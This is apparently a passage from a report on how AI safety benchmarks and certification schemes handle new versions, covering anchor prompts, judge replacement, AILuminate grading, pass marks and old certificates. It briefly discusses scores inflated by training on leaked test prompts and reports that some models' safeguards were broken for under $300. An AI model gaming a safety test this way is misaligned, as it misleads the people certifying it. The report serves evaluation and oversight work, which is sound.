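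Anchors have to stay secret longer than any other prompts, and each new version gives them another chance to leak. In the earlier example, the current systems averaged 1% on the anchors, half the older systems' rate. Suppose the current systems had trained on leaked copies and would otherwise have averaged 2%. They would then be no safer than the older systems, which would have averaged 3% on the new prompts, not the 6% estimated from the anchors. The leak makes the new prompts look twice as hard as they are, so a scheme that used this conversion to carry over its pass mark would set it too leniently.

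The publisher can look for individual anchors on which new systems do suspiciously well, but if the whole set leaks, no anchor will stand out from the others. It therefore also needs a second link, such as a few stored systems that predate the leak. It should recalculate the conversion without any anchors it suspects. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) similarly describes a method for limiting the influence of anchors with too little data, which gives more weight to anchors with more responses and drops any whose estimates have not settled.

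An anchor item's difficulty can also change without the item leaking, most clearly when it is translated. Dhar and colleagues ran about 100 language models on a mathematics test in 11 languages and a general knowledge test in seven. In each language, they used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, so they could distinguish changes in individual items from the language being harder overall. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the knowledge items had become significantly easier or harder than in English. Among the items that changed, the typical shift altered the probability of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. In Swahili, 69% of the knowledge items had changed.

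The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the tests measured ability rather than safety, so the percentages may not apply to a safety test on leading chatbots. Still, a publisher that translates its English prompts into French can't assume they will work as anchors. Safety prompts may transfer less well than arithmetic problems because they depend on slang, law and local politics. In the knowledge test, science and medicine questions kept their order of difficulty across languages better than questions in other subjects.

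### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Some researchers link tests that nobody designed to be linked. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 ability benchmarks on one scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The scale is fixed by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

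Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, but enough models had been tested on several benchmarks to link the benchmarks to one another. The method can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they have no test in common. It is less reliable for the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of these because few models do well on them at first.

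The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, an assumption Ho and colleagues call useful but not true. It predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. But Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images, where Gemini models do better. If a publisher replaced coding tasks with image tasks and used this formula to link the versions, Claude models would seem to have become less able. Epoch AI uses the method in its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, and also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics.

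The assumption is more doubtful for safety. A developer may put a lot of effort into training a chatbot to refuse questions about weapons and little into defamation, so the chatbot has no single level of safety that would predict both results. Converting scores separately for each hazard is less risky but also less precise, because with 1,000 prompts per hazard and a 1% violation rate, each system contributes only about ten violations to a conversion.

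Linking gives publishers a reason to keep old results. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) compared rankings based on ten selected benchmarks with rankings based on a pool of up to 148. The larger pool was slightly better at predicting how models ranked on held-out benchmarks, raising the rank correlation by about 0.035. They point out that a benchmark that no longer separates the best models may still separate weaker ones.

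### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has revised its widely used time horizon measure and published much of the evidence needed to link the versions. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. The formula resembles item response theory, except that METR sets each task's difficulty in advance from the human time.

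METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also updated 53 tasks and moved from its own test software to Inspect. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had scores on the first version. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that runs them, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

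The scores shifted by different amounts. Time horizons fell by 57% and 35% for two versions of GPT-4, but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. As a result, the estimated doubling time of horizons for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, which helps separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks for some of the changes. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software alone, then rose to 121 with the new tasks as well. The published 29% increase therefore combines a fall and a larger rise, although random variation between runs accounts for some of each. The software had a much smaller effect on the new tasks, where o3's horizon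 was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

For the long-term trend, METR combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the two versions give similar results, since both calculations use the same earliest points. If the time horizons of those three models had also halved, the new trend would have been steeper.

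METR could have converted the missing scores instead. Its table of changes gives old and new estimates for seven models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has only an old estimate in the table, 173 minutes, which linear equating on the logarithms of the seven models' horizons converts to about 230 minutes. But the same formula is off by about 40% from the new estimates for two of the seven models. That error may be acceptable in a chart of progress over several years, but it would be too large for deciding whether a model has crossed a limit.

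A score can also change when the tasks and the model's answers stay the same. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, where an extra term had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The formula that turns verdicts into a score is therefore also part of a benchmark version.

After this correction, METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Any publisher could run the same check on anchors that may have leaked. Most horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Most of the drop came from a few optimisation tasks, which the model is especially good at, and METR suspects that it mainly shows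 how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

### Testing a new judge on saved answers

To test a new judge, the publisher runs the old and new judges on the saved answers and compares their verdicts answer by answer. The table below shows hypothetical results for a chatbot's 12,000 answers.

| | New judge: acceptable | New judge: violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Old judge: acceptable** | 11,870 | 10 |
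| **Old judge: violation** | 40 | 80 |

The violation rate falls from 1% to 0.75%. Because both judges scored the same answers, only the 50 changed verdicts add uncertainty to this difference. Its 95% margin is about 0.12 percentage points. Scoring two separate sets of answers would have doubled that margin. Human reviewers can read all 50 disputed answers, along with a sample of the others in case both judges missed something.

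The judges agree on 99.6% of answers, but two judges that each flagged 1% of answers at random would still agree on 98%. Because chance agreement can be this high, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends measures that correct for it. The most common one, Cohen's kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is 0.76.

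A stable ranking isn't enough to approve a new judge. The judge also needs a separate check on serious failures, because it can miss them and still put the systems in the right order. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared smaller safety judges with a large one. The smallest gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44% of the answers that the large judge rated critical or high-risk. Two bigger judges did this about 10% of the time, and the large judge did it 4% of the time on a second run.

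### AILuminate's judge

Ghosh and colleagues warn that false alarms from AILuminate 1.0's judge ensemble can make a system's margin of error span more than one grade. Messing (2026) reports in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that since version 1.2, MLCommons has used a single evaluator that it trained itself. A company with a grade from version 1.0 would need to know how both judges score the same answers.

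AILuminate grades most systems relative to a reference system, but changing the judge can still change the grades. When violations are rare, the reported rate is roughly the true rate plus the rate of false alarms. Suppose a chatbot truly violates at 0.2% and the reference at 0.6%, and the old judge adds 0.8 percentage points of false alarms to each. The reported rates are 1.0% and 1.4%, a ratio of 0.71, which earns "Good". With a better judge that adds only 0.1 points, the reported rates would be 0.3% and 0.7%, a ratio of 0.43, which earns "Very Good". The same change would move a chatbot with a true rate of 2.2% from "Fair" to "Poor". False alarms bring these ratios closer to 1, so a more accurate judge can spread the grades apart even if no chatbot has changed.

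Messing, who contracts for MLCommons, measured how much the choice of judge affects verdicts. He had a panel of three judge models score 141 answers that four chatbots gave to 36 AILuminate prompts. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions mattered very little by itself. While a benchmark keeps the same judge, every system faces the same strictness, so this variance doesn't show up as noise. It appears as a jump in scores when the publisher replaces the judge.

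Messing recommends averaging scores from several judges. This would also make replacing a judge less disruptive, since replacing one of three judges shifts the average by only a third as much as the same change would shift a single judge's score. Running more prompts does not reduce the effect of differences between judges.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) objects that studies like Messing's examine variation between items, when users of a benchmark want to compare systems. This matters when the judge changes. If the new judge is equally stricter with every system, a simple conversion works. But if it is stricter only with chatbots that add long explanations to their refusals, those chatbots' developers lose out and no single conversion is fair. Messing acknowledges that his analysis doesn't separate this effect, but a bridge study that scores several systems with both judges would.

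### When a new judge needs more than a conversion

Newer judges are not reliably better or stricter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one judge model and successive releases of another. Only one step, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up, clearly improved accuracy.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares the scores that old and new versions of three models gave to 348 machine-learning research proposals. It finds three kinds of change, each of which needs a different response.

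| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strictness | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Convert the scores |
| The order of the proposals | Gemma 3 to 4 | Score everything again |
| The ability to tell proposals apart | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Don't use the new judge |

The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction for strictness could fit both. The new Mistral judge still wrote sensible comments on each proposal but gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Even for Qwen, converting the scores corrected the average far better than the individual values. A straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in how far each proposal's score moved.

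Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls on selected proposals to identify which kind of change has occurred. They set its thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried it on two new pairs of judges. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test recommended a conversion. On the larger set of proposals, the two judges put 33% on different sides of the cut-off. The conversion reduced this only to 19%, so almost one in five decisions would still have changed if a certificate had depended on the cut-off.

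Some of their warning signs don't apply to safety tests. They reject a judge that gives more than half of all answers the same score, but a safety judge that marks 99% of answers as acceptable may be working correctly. A safety benchmark would instead need human-labelled answers that include plenty of real violations, to check that the new judge can still detect them.

The same set can reveal changes in a judge that runs on a provider's servers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that an upgrade within one model family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Scoring the same 20 essays again caught four of five such shifts. One judge became unavailable during the study.

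### Changing the prompts and the judge together

If a publisher changes the test items and the judge at once and scores rise, it can't tell which change was responsible. The judge may also make different mistakes on the new prompts. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared automatic safety judges with reference labels, first on plain questions and then on adversarial versions of them. Disagreement between the judges and the labels was higher on the adversarial versions in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and hazard category.

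The publisher should therefore first have the new judge re-grade the answers to the old prompts, then run the systems on the new prompts and have it grade those answers too. If a chatbot's rate goes from 1% to 0.75% in the first step and to 1.5% in the second, the new judge lowered the rate by a quarter and the new prompts then doubled it. Human reviewers should check the new judge on both sets of prompts.

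*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes re-scoring a standing rule for a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can check the claims in AI-written research reports. The benchmark's labels change whenever an auditor accepts a better-supported answer, so every result must name the benchmark version. To compare systems over time, researchers must either use one frozen version or re-score all the saved answers under a named version. When models make the corrections, humans must recheck the labels once about 5% of the verdicts have changed.

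A safety benchmark could adopt the first two rules unchanged, but the 5% limit is far too loose. It would allow 600 changed verdicts on 12,000 answers, so a chatbot's violations could rise from 120 to 720 without requiring a review.

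## Setting and changing the pass mark

A certification scheme can use a bridge study to find what its old pass mark corresponds to on a new benchmark version, but it still has to decide what to require. Suppose the mark on version 1 is a violation rate of 1.2%, and the prompts in version 2 produce twice as many violations. A mark of 2.4% on version 2 keeps the old standard. A mark of 1.8% raises the standard, because it corresponds to 0.9% on version 1. Leaving the mark at 1.2% raises it further, to the equivalent of 0.6%, perhaps unintentionally.

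A chatbot that scored 1% on version 1 would score about 2% on version 2. It would pass at 2.4% but fail at either of the lower marks, and its owner would want to know whether the scheme had become stricter or had failed to convert the mark. Rounding can also hide a stricter standard, since rounding 2.4% down to 2% cuts the permitted violations by a sixth. When a scheme changes its mark along with the version, it should therefore publish both the converted mark and the new one, and explain any difference.

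Car safety ratings show how a scheme can raise its standard openly. MLCommons names the New Car Assessment programme as a precedent for its own work. The European version, Euro NCAP, makes its tests harder every few years and dates each rating, so buyers can see that a five-star rating from 2015 and one from 2025 reflect different requirements.

A pass mark can also move without anyone deciding to change it, if it depends on how well other systems do. Most of AILuminate's grades work this way.

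### AILuminate's grading scale

Ghosh and colleagues calculate a grade from two numbers. One is the violation rate of the system under test, S_SUT. The other is a relative score, which compares this rate with that of a reference system:

S* = S_SUT ÷ S_ref.

The last two columns of the table show the violation rates that earn each grade with two different references.

| Grade | Rule | Reference at 1.0% | Reference at 0.6% |
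|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S_SUT ≤ 0.1% | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* ≤ 0.5 | Up to 0.5% | Up to 0.3% |
| Good | 0.5 < S* < 1.5 | 0.5% to 1.5% | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Fair | 1.5 ≤ S* < 3 | 1.5% to 3% | 0.9% to 1.8% |
| Poor | S* ≥ 3 | 3% or more | 1.8% or more |

Only the Excellent grade has an absolute limit, which no system had reached when version 1.0 appeared. A certificate would need one exact rule for this limit, because the formula and the MLCommons FAQ differ. Under the formula, a system with exactly 12 violations in 12,000 answers (0.1%) is Excellent, but the FAQ's limit is less than 0.1%, which would make the same system Very Good at best.

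MLCommons uses the same scale for each hazard, where 0.1% means one violation in 1,000 answers. A system with a true violation rate of 0.3% could still produce no violations on 1,000 prompts, so an Excellent grade for a single hazard is weak evidence that the system meets the 0.1% limit.

The reference combines the two best "accessible" systems, which MLCommons defines as open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Its score is the higher of their two violation rates, overall and for each hazard. At least two small open models therefore always earn Good or better, which shows that developers without huge models can reach that grade.

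Using the second-best model as the reference instead of the best makes a large difference. Gemma 2 9b is small enough to count as accessible, and MLCommons rates it Very Good on its English results page, so it must have had at most half as many violations as the reference. If MLCommons had used Gemma as the reference, every relative score would have at least doubled, and any system with a relative score between 0.75 and 1.5 would have dropped from Good to Fair or Poor.

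MLCommons grades Gemma as only Good on the French results page. This doesn't show that Gemma is less safe in French, because its violation rate could be the same as in English while the second-best model does better in French.

The MLCommons FAQ also describes Good in two different ways, as a "competitive level of safety" in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" in the next. A relative score can support the first description, but the second is a judgement about how much harm people should tolerate, and comparing a chatbot with a small open model can't settle that.

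### When the reference changes

A chatbot with a violation rate of 1.2% is graded Good when the reference rate is 1.0%. If small open models improve and the reference rate falls to 0.6%, the same chatbot is graded Fair even though its answers haven't changed, and at 0.4% it is graded Poor. If the developers of those models neglect safety and the reference rate rises to 2.5%, the chatbot is graded Very Good.

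Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and see this as a way to raise expectations over time. If the reference improves a lot, however, the fixed limit for Excellent will conflict with the relative limits for other grades. With a reference at 0.2%, Very Good would require a rate of 0.1% or less, the same as Excellent, so no system could be graded Very Good. If the reference reached 0.05%, a system at 0.1% would meet the rule for Excellent and, with a relative score of 2, the rule for Fair as well. MLCommons would have to say which rule takes priority.

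A relative mark has an advantage when a publisher replaces the prompts. If the new prompts double every system's violation rate, including the reference's, the grades stay the same without any conversion. But the new prompts may be especially hard for the small open models that set the reference. If the reference goes from 1.0% to 3.0% while a chatbot goes from 1.6% to 3.2%, the chatbot's relative score falls from 1.6 to 1.07, and its grade rises from Fair to Good because the reference's rate tripled while its own doubled.

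The grades also depend on which models are candidates for the reference. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes MLCommons's newer test of resistance to jailbreaks, which keeps the same five grades but counts models with up to 31 billion parameters as accessible. Adding candidates can lower the second-best violation rate but never raise it, so a larger pool can make the grades stricter but not more lenient. Removing candidates has the opposite effect.

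In the jailbreak test, MLCommons chose models by their downloads over the previous month, with at most one per company in each size class. It selected ten but lost two when a hosting company changed its catalogue, and only three of the remaining eight were accessible ones. If either of the missing models was small and would have ranked among the best two, its absence made the grades more lenient. The developers of the graded systems had no influence over this.

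Maple and colleagues use the same fixed reference for plain prompts and jailbreaks, so a system's two grades are comparable. A certification scheme could also fix the reference for the life of a benchmark version and publish the reference's violation rate. Readers could then translate a grade of Good into an absolute limit, such as "below 1.5% on version 1", and any change to the reference would need a public decision.

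### Relative and absolute marks

The main argument for a relative mark is that it requires something developers have already achieved. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published a minimum standard for the safeguards of leading AI models, made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of the four models tested resisted FAR.AI's attacks, while breaking the safeguards of each of the other two cost less than $300. The developers of the two weaker models can hardly object that better protection is impossible. FAR.AI's standard is a list of defences rather than a ratio of scores, but it has the same limitation as AILuminate's Good, because it won't require a necessary defence that no developer uses.

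Relative marks also suit benchmarks whose scores have no clear meaning outside the test. AILuminate's prompts are artificial, and nobody knows how a 1.2% violation rate on them relates to the rate in real conversations. Comparing two systems on the same prompts avoids that question and cancels some of the judge's errors.

An absolute mark is easier to defend to the people the certificate is meant to protect. Parents who want to know whether a chatbot might encourage a child to self-harm learn little from hearing that it does so about as often as a good small model. An absolute mark also lets companies plan. If the limit is 1.2%, a company can build a chatbot with a violation rate of 0.8% and know that a competitor's next release won't invalidate its certificate.

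The drawback of an absolute mark is that the judge's errors count in full toward a system's score. A judge that wrongly flags 0.8% of acceptable answers would give even a perfectly safe chatbot a violation rate of 0.8%, so no system could be rated Excellent. The 0.1% limit for Excellent makes sense only if the judge wrongly flags less than 0.1% of acceptable answers.

For a certificate, an absolute mark that stays fixed for each benchmark version seems better, with the relative grade printed beside it as information. At each review, the scheme's operators can check what the best systems achieve and decide whether to raise the mark. This keeps most of the benefit of a relative mark, but somebody has to take responsibility for each increase. A fixed mark would also suit the planned Risk Label, which MLCommons (2026) wants to be a "consistent, comparable indicator of model safety", because labels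 from different years would not be comparable if each used a different reference.

### A fixed percentage with changing questions

China's national standard for generative AI services offered to the public, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets an absolute pass mark (English translation: Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). At least 90% of a service's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. These range from discrimination and privacy violations to political content, such as incitement to subvert state power, so the mark partly measures political compliance.

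The standard's reference method starts with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which testers update at least once a month. They draw at least 1,000 questions at random for people to check and at least 1,000 for software to check, and the service must reach 90% on both.

The pass mark stays the same, but the difficulty of the questions may change. The instructions for the question bank set its minimum size and coverage but don't require new questions to be as hard as the old ones. If a service answers 92% of the old questions acceptably but only 86% of the new ones, replacing half the bank lowers its result to 89%, and the service fails even though it hasn't changed. Easier questions would let a worse service pass. The standard applies to service providers, who may write the questions themselves, so two companies that score 90% may have passed very different tests. Scores therefore need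 to be linked between versions even when the pass mark is fixed.

The 90% is also an average across risks with very different numbers of questions. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 for each of the other 14, which include harm to people's health and violations of privacy. If a 2,000-question bank had only 20 questions for each of those 14 risks, a service could fail every question on ten of them and still answer 90% of the bank acceptably.

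An overall mark for AILuminate would have a similar weakness. A chatbot with 144 violations in 12,000 answers would meet a mark of 1.2% even if all 144 concerned indiscriminate weapons, a failure rate of 14.4% on that hazard. A scheme can prevent this with a separate mark for each hazard, but then a good system is more likely to fail by chance. A chatbot with an independent 5% risk of failing each of 12 hazards by chance has a 46% risk of failing at least one. Marks for single hazards therefore have to be more lenient than the overall mark, or each hazard needs more prompts.

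Unlike AILuminate, the Chinese standard prevents a chatbot from scoring well by refusing everything. The Standardization Administration of China adds two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions that a service must refuse and one of questions on similar subjects that it must answer. When tested on at least 300 questions from each bank, the service must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second.

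### How expert panels set marks

Examination boards have long had to decide how many correct answers are enough. One of their most common procedures is the Angoff method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. For each question, each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these probabilities, averaged over the experts:

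pass mark = (1 ÷ J) Σ_j Σ_i p_ij,

where J is the number of experts and p_ij is expert j's estimate for question i. If three experts' estimates for a 100-question exam add up to 62, 66 and 70, the mark is 66.

In most modern versions, the experts then discuss the questions they disagree on. They may see how real candidates did and how many would fail at the proposed mark, and they can revise their estimates. The remaining disagreement shows how uncertain the mark is. If the totals of ten experts have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of their average is 5 ÷ √10, or about 1.6 points.

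The method works because teachers and doctors have met many candidates who were only just good enough. Few people have comparable experience with chatbots, which may handle a difficult request well and fail on an easy one with unusual wording. Experts would also have to judge whether a barely acceptable chatbot fails a given prompt 1% or 2% of the time. Nobody can do this reliably from reading the prompt, yet the choice between those two figures would double or halve the pass mark.

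The most serious difficulty is that it isn't obvious what counts as a barely acceptable chatbot. A nursing exam panel can ask what a new nurse needs to know, but a safety panel has to decide how many harmful answers the public should tolerate in return for a useful product, which is partly a political question. Besides AI experts, the safety panel needs people who know the harms, such as doctors and police officers, and people who might suffer them. Ghosh and colleagues don't derive AILuminate's limits of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 from any estimate of harm.

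Judging complete systems would probably work better than judging prompts. Examination boards do something similar in the contrasting-groups method, where experts who haven't seen candidates' scores sort them into those who should pass and those who should not. For a safety benchmark, the panel would read answers from perhaps 20 chatbots, including many of the violations, along with an estimate of how often each kind occurs. Suppose the panel accepts 12 chatbots, with violation rates from 0.2% to 1.3%, and rejects eight, with rates from 1.0% to 4%. The pass mark should then fall between 1.0% and 1.3%.

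This method also makes the next version change easier. The scheme can include the borderline chatbots in its bridge study to see where the old standard falls on the new version. The panel only needs to meet again if the scheme wants to change the standard.

A panel could also derive the pass mark from the amount of harm it is willing to accept. Suppose it decides that an operator may give at most 50 harmful answers a year to users who mention self-harm, and the operator expects 20,000 messages a year from those users. The highest acceptable violation rate in real use is then 50 ÷ 20,000 = 0.25%. If the benchmark's prompts produce violations four times as often as real messages do, the pass mark is a violation rate of 1% on the benchmark. Somebody would have to measure that factor of four from real conversations, and a larger operator would need a stricter mark to stay within the same number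 of harmful answers, but the panel would have to state how much harm it accepts. Both procedures are proposals for AI safety tests, and either would take far more work than choosing a round number.

### Systems near the mark

However a scheme sets its mark, some systems will score too close to it for a clear verdict. This is more common with a relative mark, because the reference's score also has a margin of error. Suppose a chatbot has 144 violations in 12,000 answers and the reference has 120, a ratio of 1.2. If the two results are independent, the 95% range for the ratio is about 0.94 to 1.53, which just reaches into Fair. For a single hazard, with 12 violations against 10 in 1,000 answers, the range is about 0.5 to 2.8, so the chatbot could be almost Very Good or almost Poor.

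The judge's mistakes add to this. If a judge misses a share a of the violations and wrongly flags a share b of the acceptable answers, a system with a true violation rate p has a measured rate of

m = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b, so p = (m − b) ÷ (1 − a − b).

A chatbot might have a measured violation rate of 1.5%, based on a judge that misses 10% of violations. If human checks show only that the judge wrongly flags between 0.2% and 0.6% of acceptable answers, the chatbot's true violation rate could be anywhere from 1.0% to 1.4%. A scheme that allows a true rate of at most 1.2% couldn't determine whether this chatbot passes. MLCommons tells companies in its FAQ that AILuminate has enough prompts to limit the effect of false judgements, but extra prompts can't correct a judge that is consistently too strict.

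This correction works only if the error rates were measured on answers like those in the benchmark. Maple and colleagues report that their judge missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable answers. Yet it flagged only 18.65% of all answers to jailbreak prompts, which the correction would turn into a true violation rate of −42%. The answers that people labelled to measure the error rates must have been much harder to judge than the average answer in the benchmark. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the violation rates as precise and rely instead on grades relative to a reference, which cancel the errors common to all systems. But they also note that errors may vary with the length and format of an answer, and relative grades don't remove those errors.

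A scheme's operators therefore have to choose which kind of mistake they would rather make. The table compares three rules for a pass mark of 1.2% on 12,000 prompts. It accounts only for chance in the selection of prompts and treats 95% confidence as proof.

| Rule for passing | Most violations allowed | Chance of failing a chatbot with a true rate of 1.0% | Chance of passing a chatbot with a true rate of 1.4% |
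|---|---|---|---|
| The result proves a rate below 1.2% | 124 | 34% | Under 0.1% |
| The measured rate is at most 1.2% | 144 | 1% | 3% |
| The result does not prove a rate above 1.2% | 164 | Under 0.1% | 40% |

The right rule depends on the hazard. Wrongly passing a chatbot that helps people make nerve gas could lead to many deaths, so for that hazard the developer should have to prove that its system's violation rate is below the pass mark. For sexual content, where a violation usually does much less damage, a scheme might accept the measured rate as it is.

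Safety margins can also add up. MLCommons already tunes AILuminate's judge to err on the strict side. If a panel then chooses the lower end of its range for the pass mark, and the scheme also demands proof that a system meets it, a good chatbot may fail because three groups have each added a margin without knowing about the others. The panel and the scheme should first estimate how many false alarms the judge adds, then decide how much more caution they want.

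A scheme could also use different rules for new applicants and existing holders. It might require proof that a new chatbot is below 1.2%, but withdraw a certificate only with proof that the chatbot is above it. Holders would then rarely lose a certificate through bad luck. But a certified chatbot with 140 violations could keep its certificate while a new one with the same number could not get one. A competitor would have good reason to call this unfair, and a holder whose system had become slightly worse could stay certified for years.

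## What happens to certificates issued under the old version

After a scheme adopts a new benchmark version and sets its pass mark, it must decide what to do with the certificates it has already issued. Suppose it has certified 60 chatbots on version 1, each for two years, and now switches to version 2. Some holders passed last week, while others are due for renewal next month. The scheme's decision determines who pays for new tests and how buyers interpret an old certificate.

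### Five choices

| Choice | Who bears most of the cost | What a buyer is likely to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Leave each certificate valid until it expires | Buyers, who rely on older evidence | All certified chatbots passed the same test |
| End all old certificates on one date | Holders, who have to qualify again earlier than planned | After that date, every certified chatbot meets the new requirements |
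| Move old certificates to a historical list | Buyers, who have to judge the risk themselves | The chatbot passed once, but nobody has checked it lately |
| Call in affected certificates for a new test | Holders, unless the scheme pays | The result is in doubt until the new test |
| Withdraw old certificates at once | Holders, who may lose sales, and customers who need a replacement | The chatbot is unsafe, even if only the test was at fault |

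Leaving existing certificates alone, or grandfathering, is the cheapest choice for holders. If the scheme issued its 60 certificates at a steady rate over the past two years, 30 of them would still be valid a year after the switch. Grandfathering also makes the old test attractive, because a chatbot that would fail version 2 could pass version 1 on the last day it is offered and stay certified for two more years. The scheme can prevent this by closing version 1 to new applicants as soon as version 2 is ready.

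A common date avoids such differences but creates a queue. If the testing bodies can handle ten chatbots a month, testing all 60 takes six months. With a three-month deadline, 30 holders would lose their certificates no matter how safe their chatbots were.

Four older schemes outside AI have already had to make similar choices.

### ISO/IEC 27001: one date for everyone

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers an organisation's routines rather than a product's test score. ISO published a new edition on 25 October 2022 to replace the one from 2013. In *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023), the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that check certifiers, gave everyone 36 months from the end of October 2022 to switch.

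| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | Accreditation bodies are ready to assess certifiers against the new edition |
| 31 October 2023 | Certifiers have completed their own transition |
| 30 April 2024 | Certifiers use only the new edition for first certificates and renewals |
| 31 October 2025 | All holders have moved to the new edition |

Certifiers therefore had to be ready two years before the last certificate holders. An AI scheme could follow the same order by starting the holders' transition period only after the testing bodies have version 2 running and have checked its judge.

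The new edition required little of certificate holders. Its list of security controls shrank from 114 to 93, of which 11 were new and the rest were merged or updated versions of old ones. IAF required at least half a day of auditor time for a transition made during a renewal audit, and at least one day otherwise. The auditor could not rely on documents alone and had to check that the holder's new controls worked. A holder that switched during its certificate's three-year term kept the original expiry date. Because auditors visit every year, holders could normally switch at a regular visit between April 2024 and the deadline.

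Holders that missed the deadline lost their certificates. The Irish certifier NSAI announced that old certificates would expire and it would formally withdraw certification after 31 October 2025. Five weeks before the deadline, another certifier, SGS, published *Last Chance to Transition to ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2025). SGS offered to try to fit in late customers but made no promises, because auditors might not be available. It also warned of lost business, contract problems and fines. SGS sells these audits and so benefits from urgency, but the shortage of auditors was a real risk for anyone who had waited.

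The common date meant that from November 2025 every valid certificate referred to the 2022 edition, so buyers no longer had to ask which edition a supplier had used.

An AI scheme could not use the same timetable. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it, half the length of the ISO transition. If a benchmark changed every year and each old version remained acceptable for 36 months, certificates for four versions could be valid at once. Certificate holders would also face a different task. A company that lacks one of the 11 new controls can add it and show it to the auditor, but a developer whose chatbot fails new prompts may have to retrain the model without knowing whether it will then pass.

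### FIPS 140: a historical list

FIPS 140 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data inside a product. The US standards institute NIST runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. NIST regards data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unprotected, so a module's status matters to anyone who sells to US agencies.

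The programme once had a generous grandfathering rule. FIPS 140-2 replaced FIPS 140-1 in May 2001, and after a year the programme stopped testing modules against the old standard. But NIST still recognised all earlier validations and let agencies keep buying the old modules. An agency could choose to accept only modules validated against FIPS 140-2.

When the standard next changed, from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3, NIST set a time limit on old validations. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the government approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, and the programme began accepting modules for validation under it in September 2020. The programme stopped taking most new FIPS 140-2 submissions a year later and all of them in April 2022. Modules that had already passed could stay on the active list for five years after validation, but no later than 21 September 2026. The remaining FIPS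 140-2 certificates were then due to move to a historical list, seven and a half years after FIPS 140-3 was approved.

*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) also dates the move to 21 September, while NIST's schedule gives 22 September. By late November, NIST's active list had 771 certificates, fewer than the 854 FIPS 140-3 records in a collection described in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). One would expect this if the old certificates had left the list.

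NIST distinguishes historical certificates from revoked ones. A historical certificate has not been updated to reflect the latest guidance, so it may no longer describe correctly how to use the module. A revoked certificate is invalid, and sellers may not cite it at all. The same distinction would be useful for AI certificates because it would separate a chatbot that passed an outdated test from one that should never have passed.

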